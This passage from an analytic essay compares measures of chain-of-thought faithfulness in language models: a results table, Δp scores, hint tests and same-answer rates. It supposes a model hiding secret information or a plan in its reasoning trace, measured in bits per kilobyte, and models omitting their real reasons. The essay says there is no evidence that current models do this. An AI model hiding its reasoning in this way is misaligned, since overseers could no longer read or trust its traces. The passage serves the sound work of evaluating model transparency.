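| OpenBookQA | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| LogiQA | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The tasks fall in the same order for all five models, and for the three tasks used in both studies, that order reverses the 2023 one. Models now appear most faithful on ARC-Easy. On GSM8K, where models can seldom predict the answer with confidence before working through the problem, no model averages more than 0.17. The measure still seems to reflect accuracy, but in the opposite direction.

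The same limit could explain why the paper finds larger models more faithful. When the experimenters removed the shared features from the run with a trace, the smaller Qwen model scored 0.70 on OpenBookQA and the larger one scored 0.83. But when each score is divided by the drop they measured after removing every feature that had been active in the direct run, the result is 0.94 for both models. On LogiQA, the same calculation leaves a small gap, with 0.90 for the smaller model and 0.96 for the larger one.

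Even a perfect version of this measure would reveal little about what a reader can learn from the trace. The experimenters found that some of the shared concepts that mattered most to the answer never appeared in the text.

### Which measure should a general claim rest on?

Reasonable measures can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same question. Larger models looked less faithful when measured by the same-answer rate, but they look more faithful when measured by Δ*p*. In a small comparison on one model and one task, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* found correlations of only about 0.10 between Δ*p* and the older text-editing tests. The paper takes this as a sign that the measures capture different aspects of faithfulness. If so, a claim that one model is "more faithful" than another is incomplete unless the aspect is specified.

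Chen and colleagues found in their hint tests that unfaithful traces tended to be longer and more convoluted than faithful ones. A developer might conclude that training models to be brief would make their reasoning more faithful.

Now suppose the developer instead measures how much secret information a model can encode in each kilobyte of text. A model trained to be brief might learn to choose its words carefully, and so become better at hiding meaning in them. If it could hide 40 bits per kilobyte and a wordier model only 10, the brief model would look four times worse. There is no evidence that current models behave this way, but the measure is reasonable and could reverse the conclusion.

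The choice of unit could even change which model looks worse. If the brief model writes one kilobyte per question and can hide 40 bits in it, and the wordy model writes five kilobytes and can hide 50 bits, the wordy model is slightly worse per trace, but the brief model hides four times as much per kilobyte. The better unit depends on the danger. For a secret plan, the total per trace matters more, since a plan needs a certain amount of information however long the text is.

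A model could do well on hint tests and badly on the measure of hidden bits. To support a general claim about faithfulness, a developer could test for every known failure, but some of those tests put models in situations they would never normally meet. The developer could instead concentrate on hidden codes, because they could let a model reason at length in a way nobody can read, but this would miss a model that leaves out its reason for an answer.

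The developer could also measure, instead of faithfulness, only whether a reader can predict from the trace what the model will do. But a trace might show that a model is about to delete a file without showing why, and a reader who knew the reason might expect very different behaviour next time.
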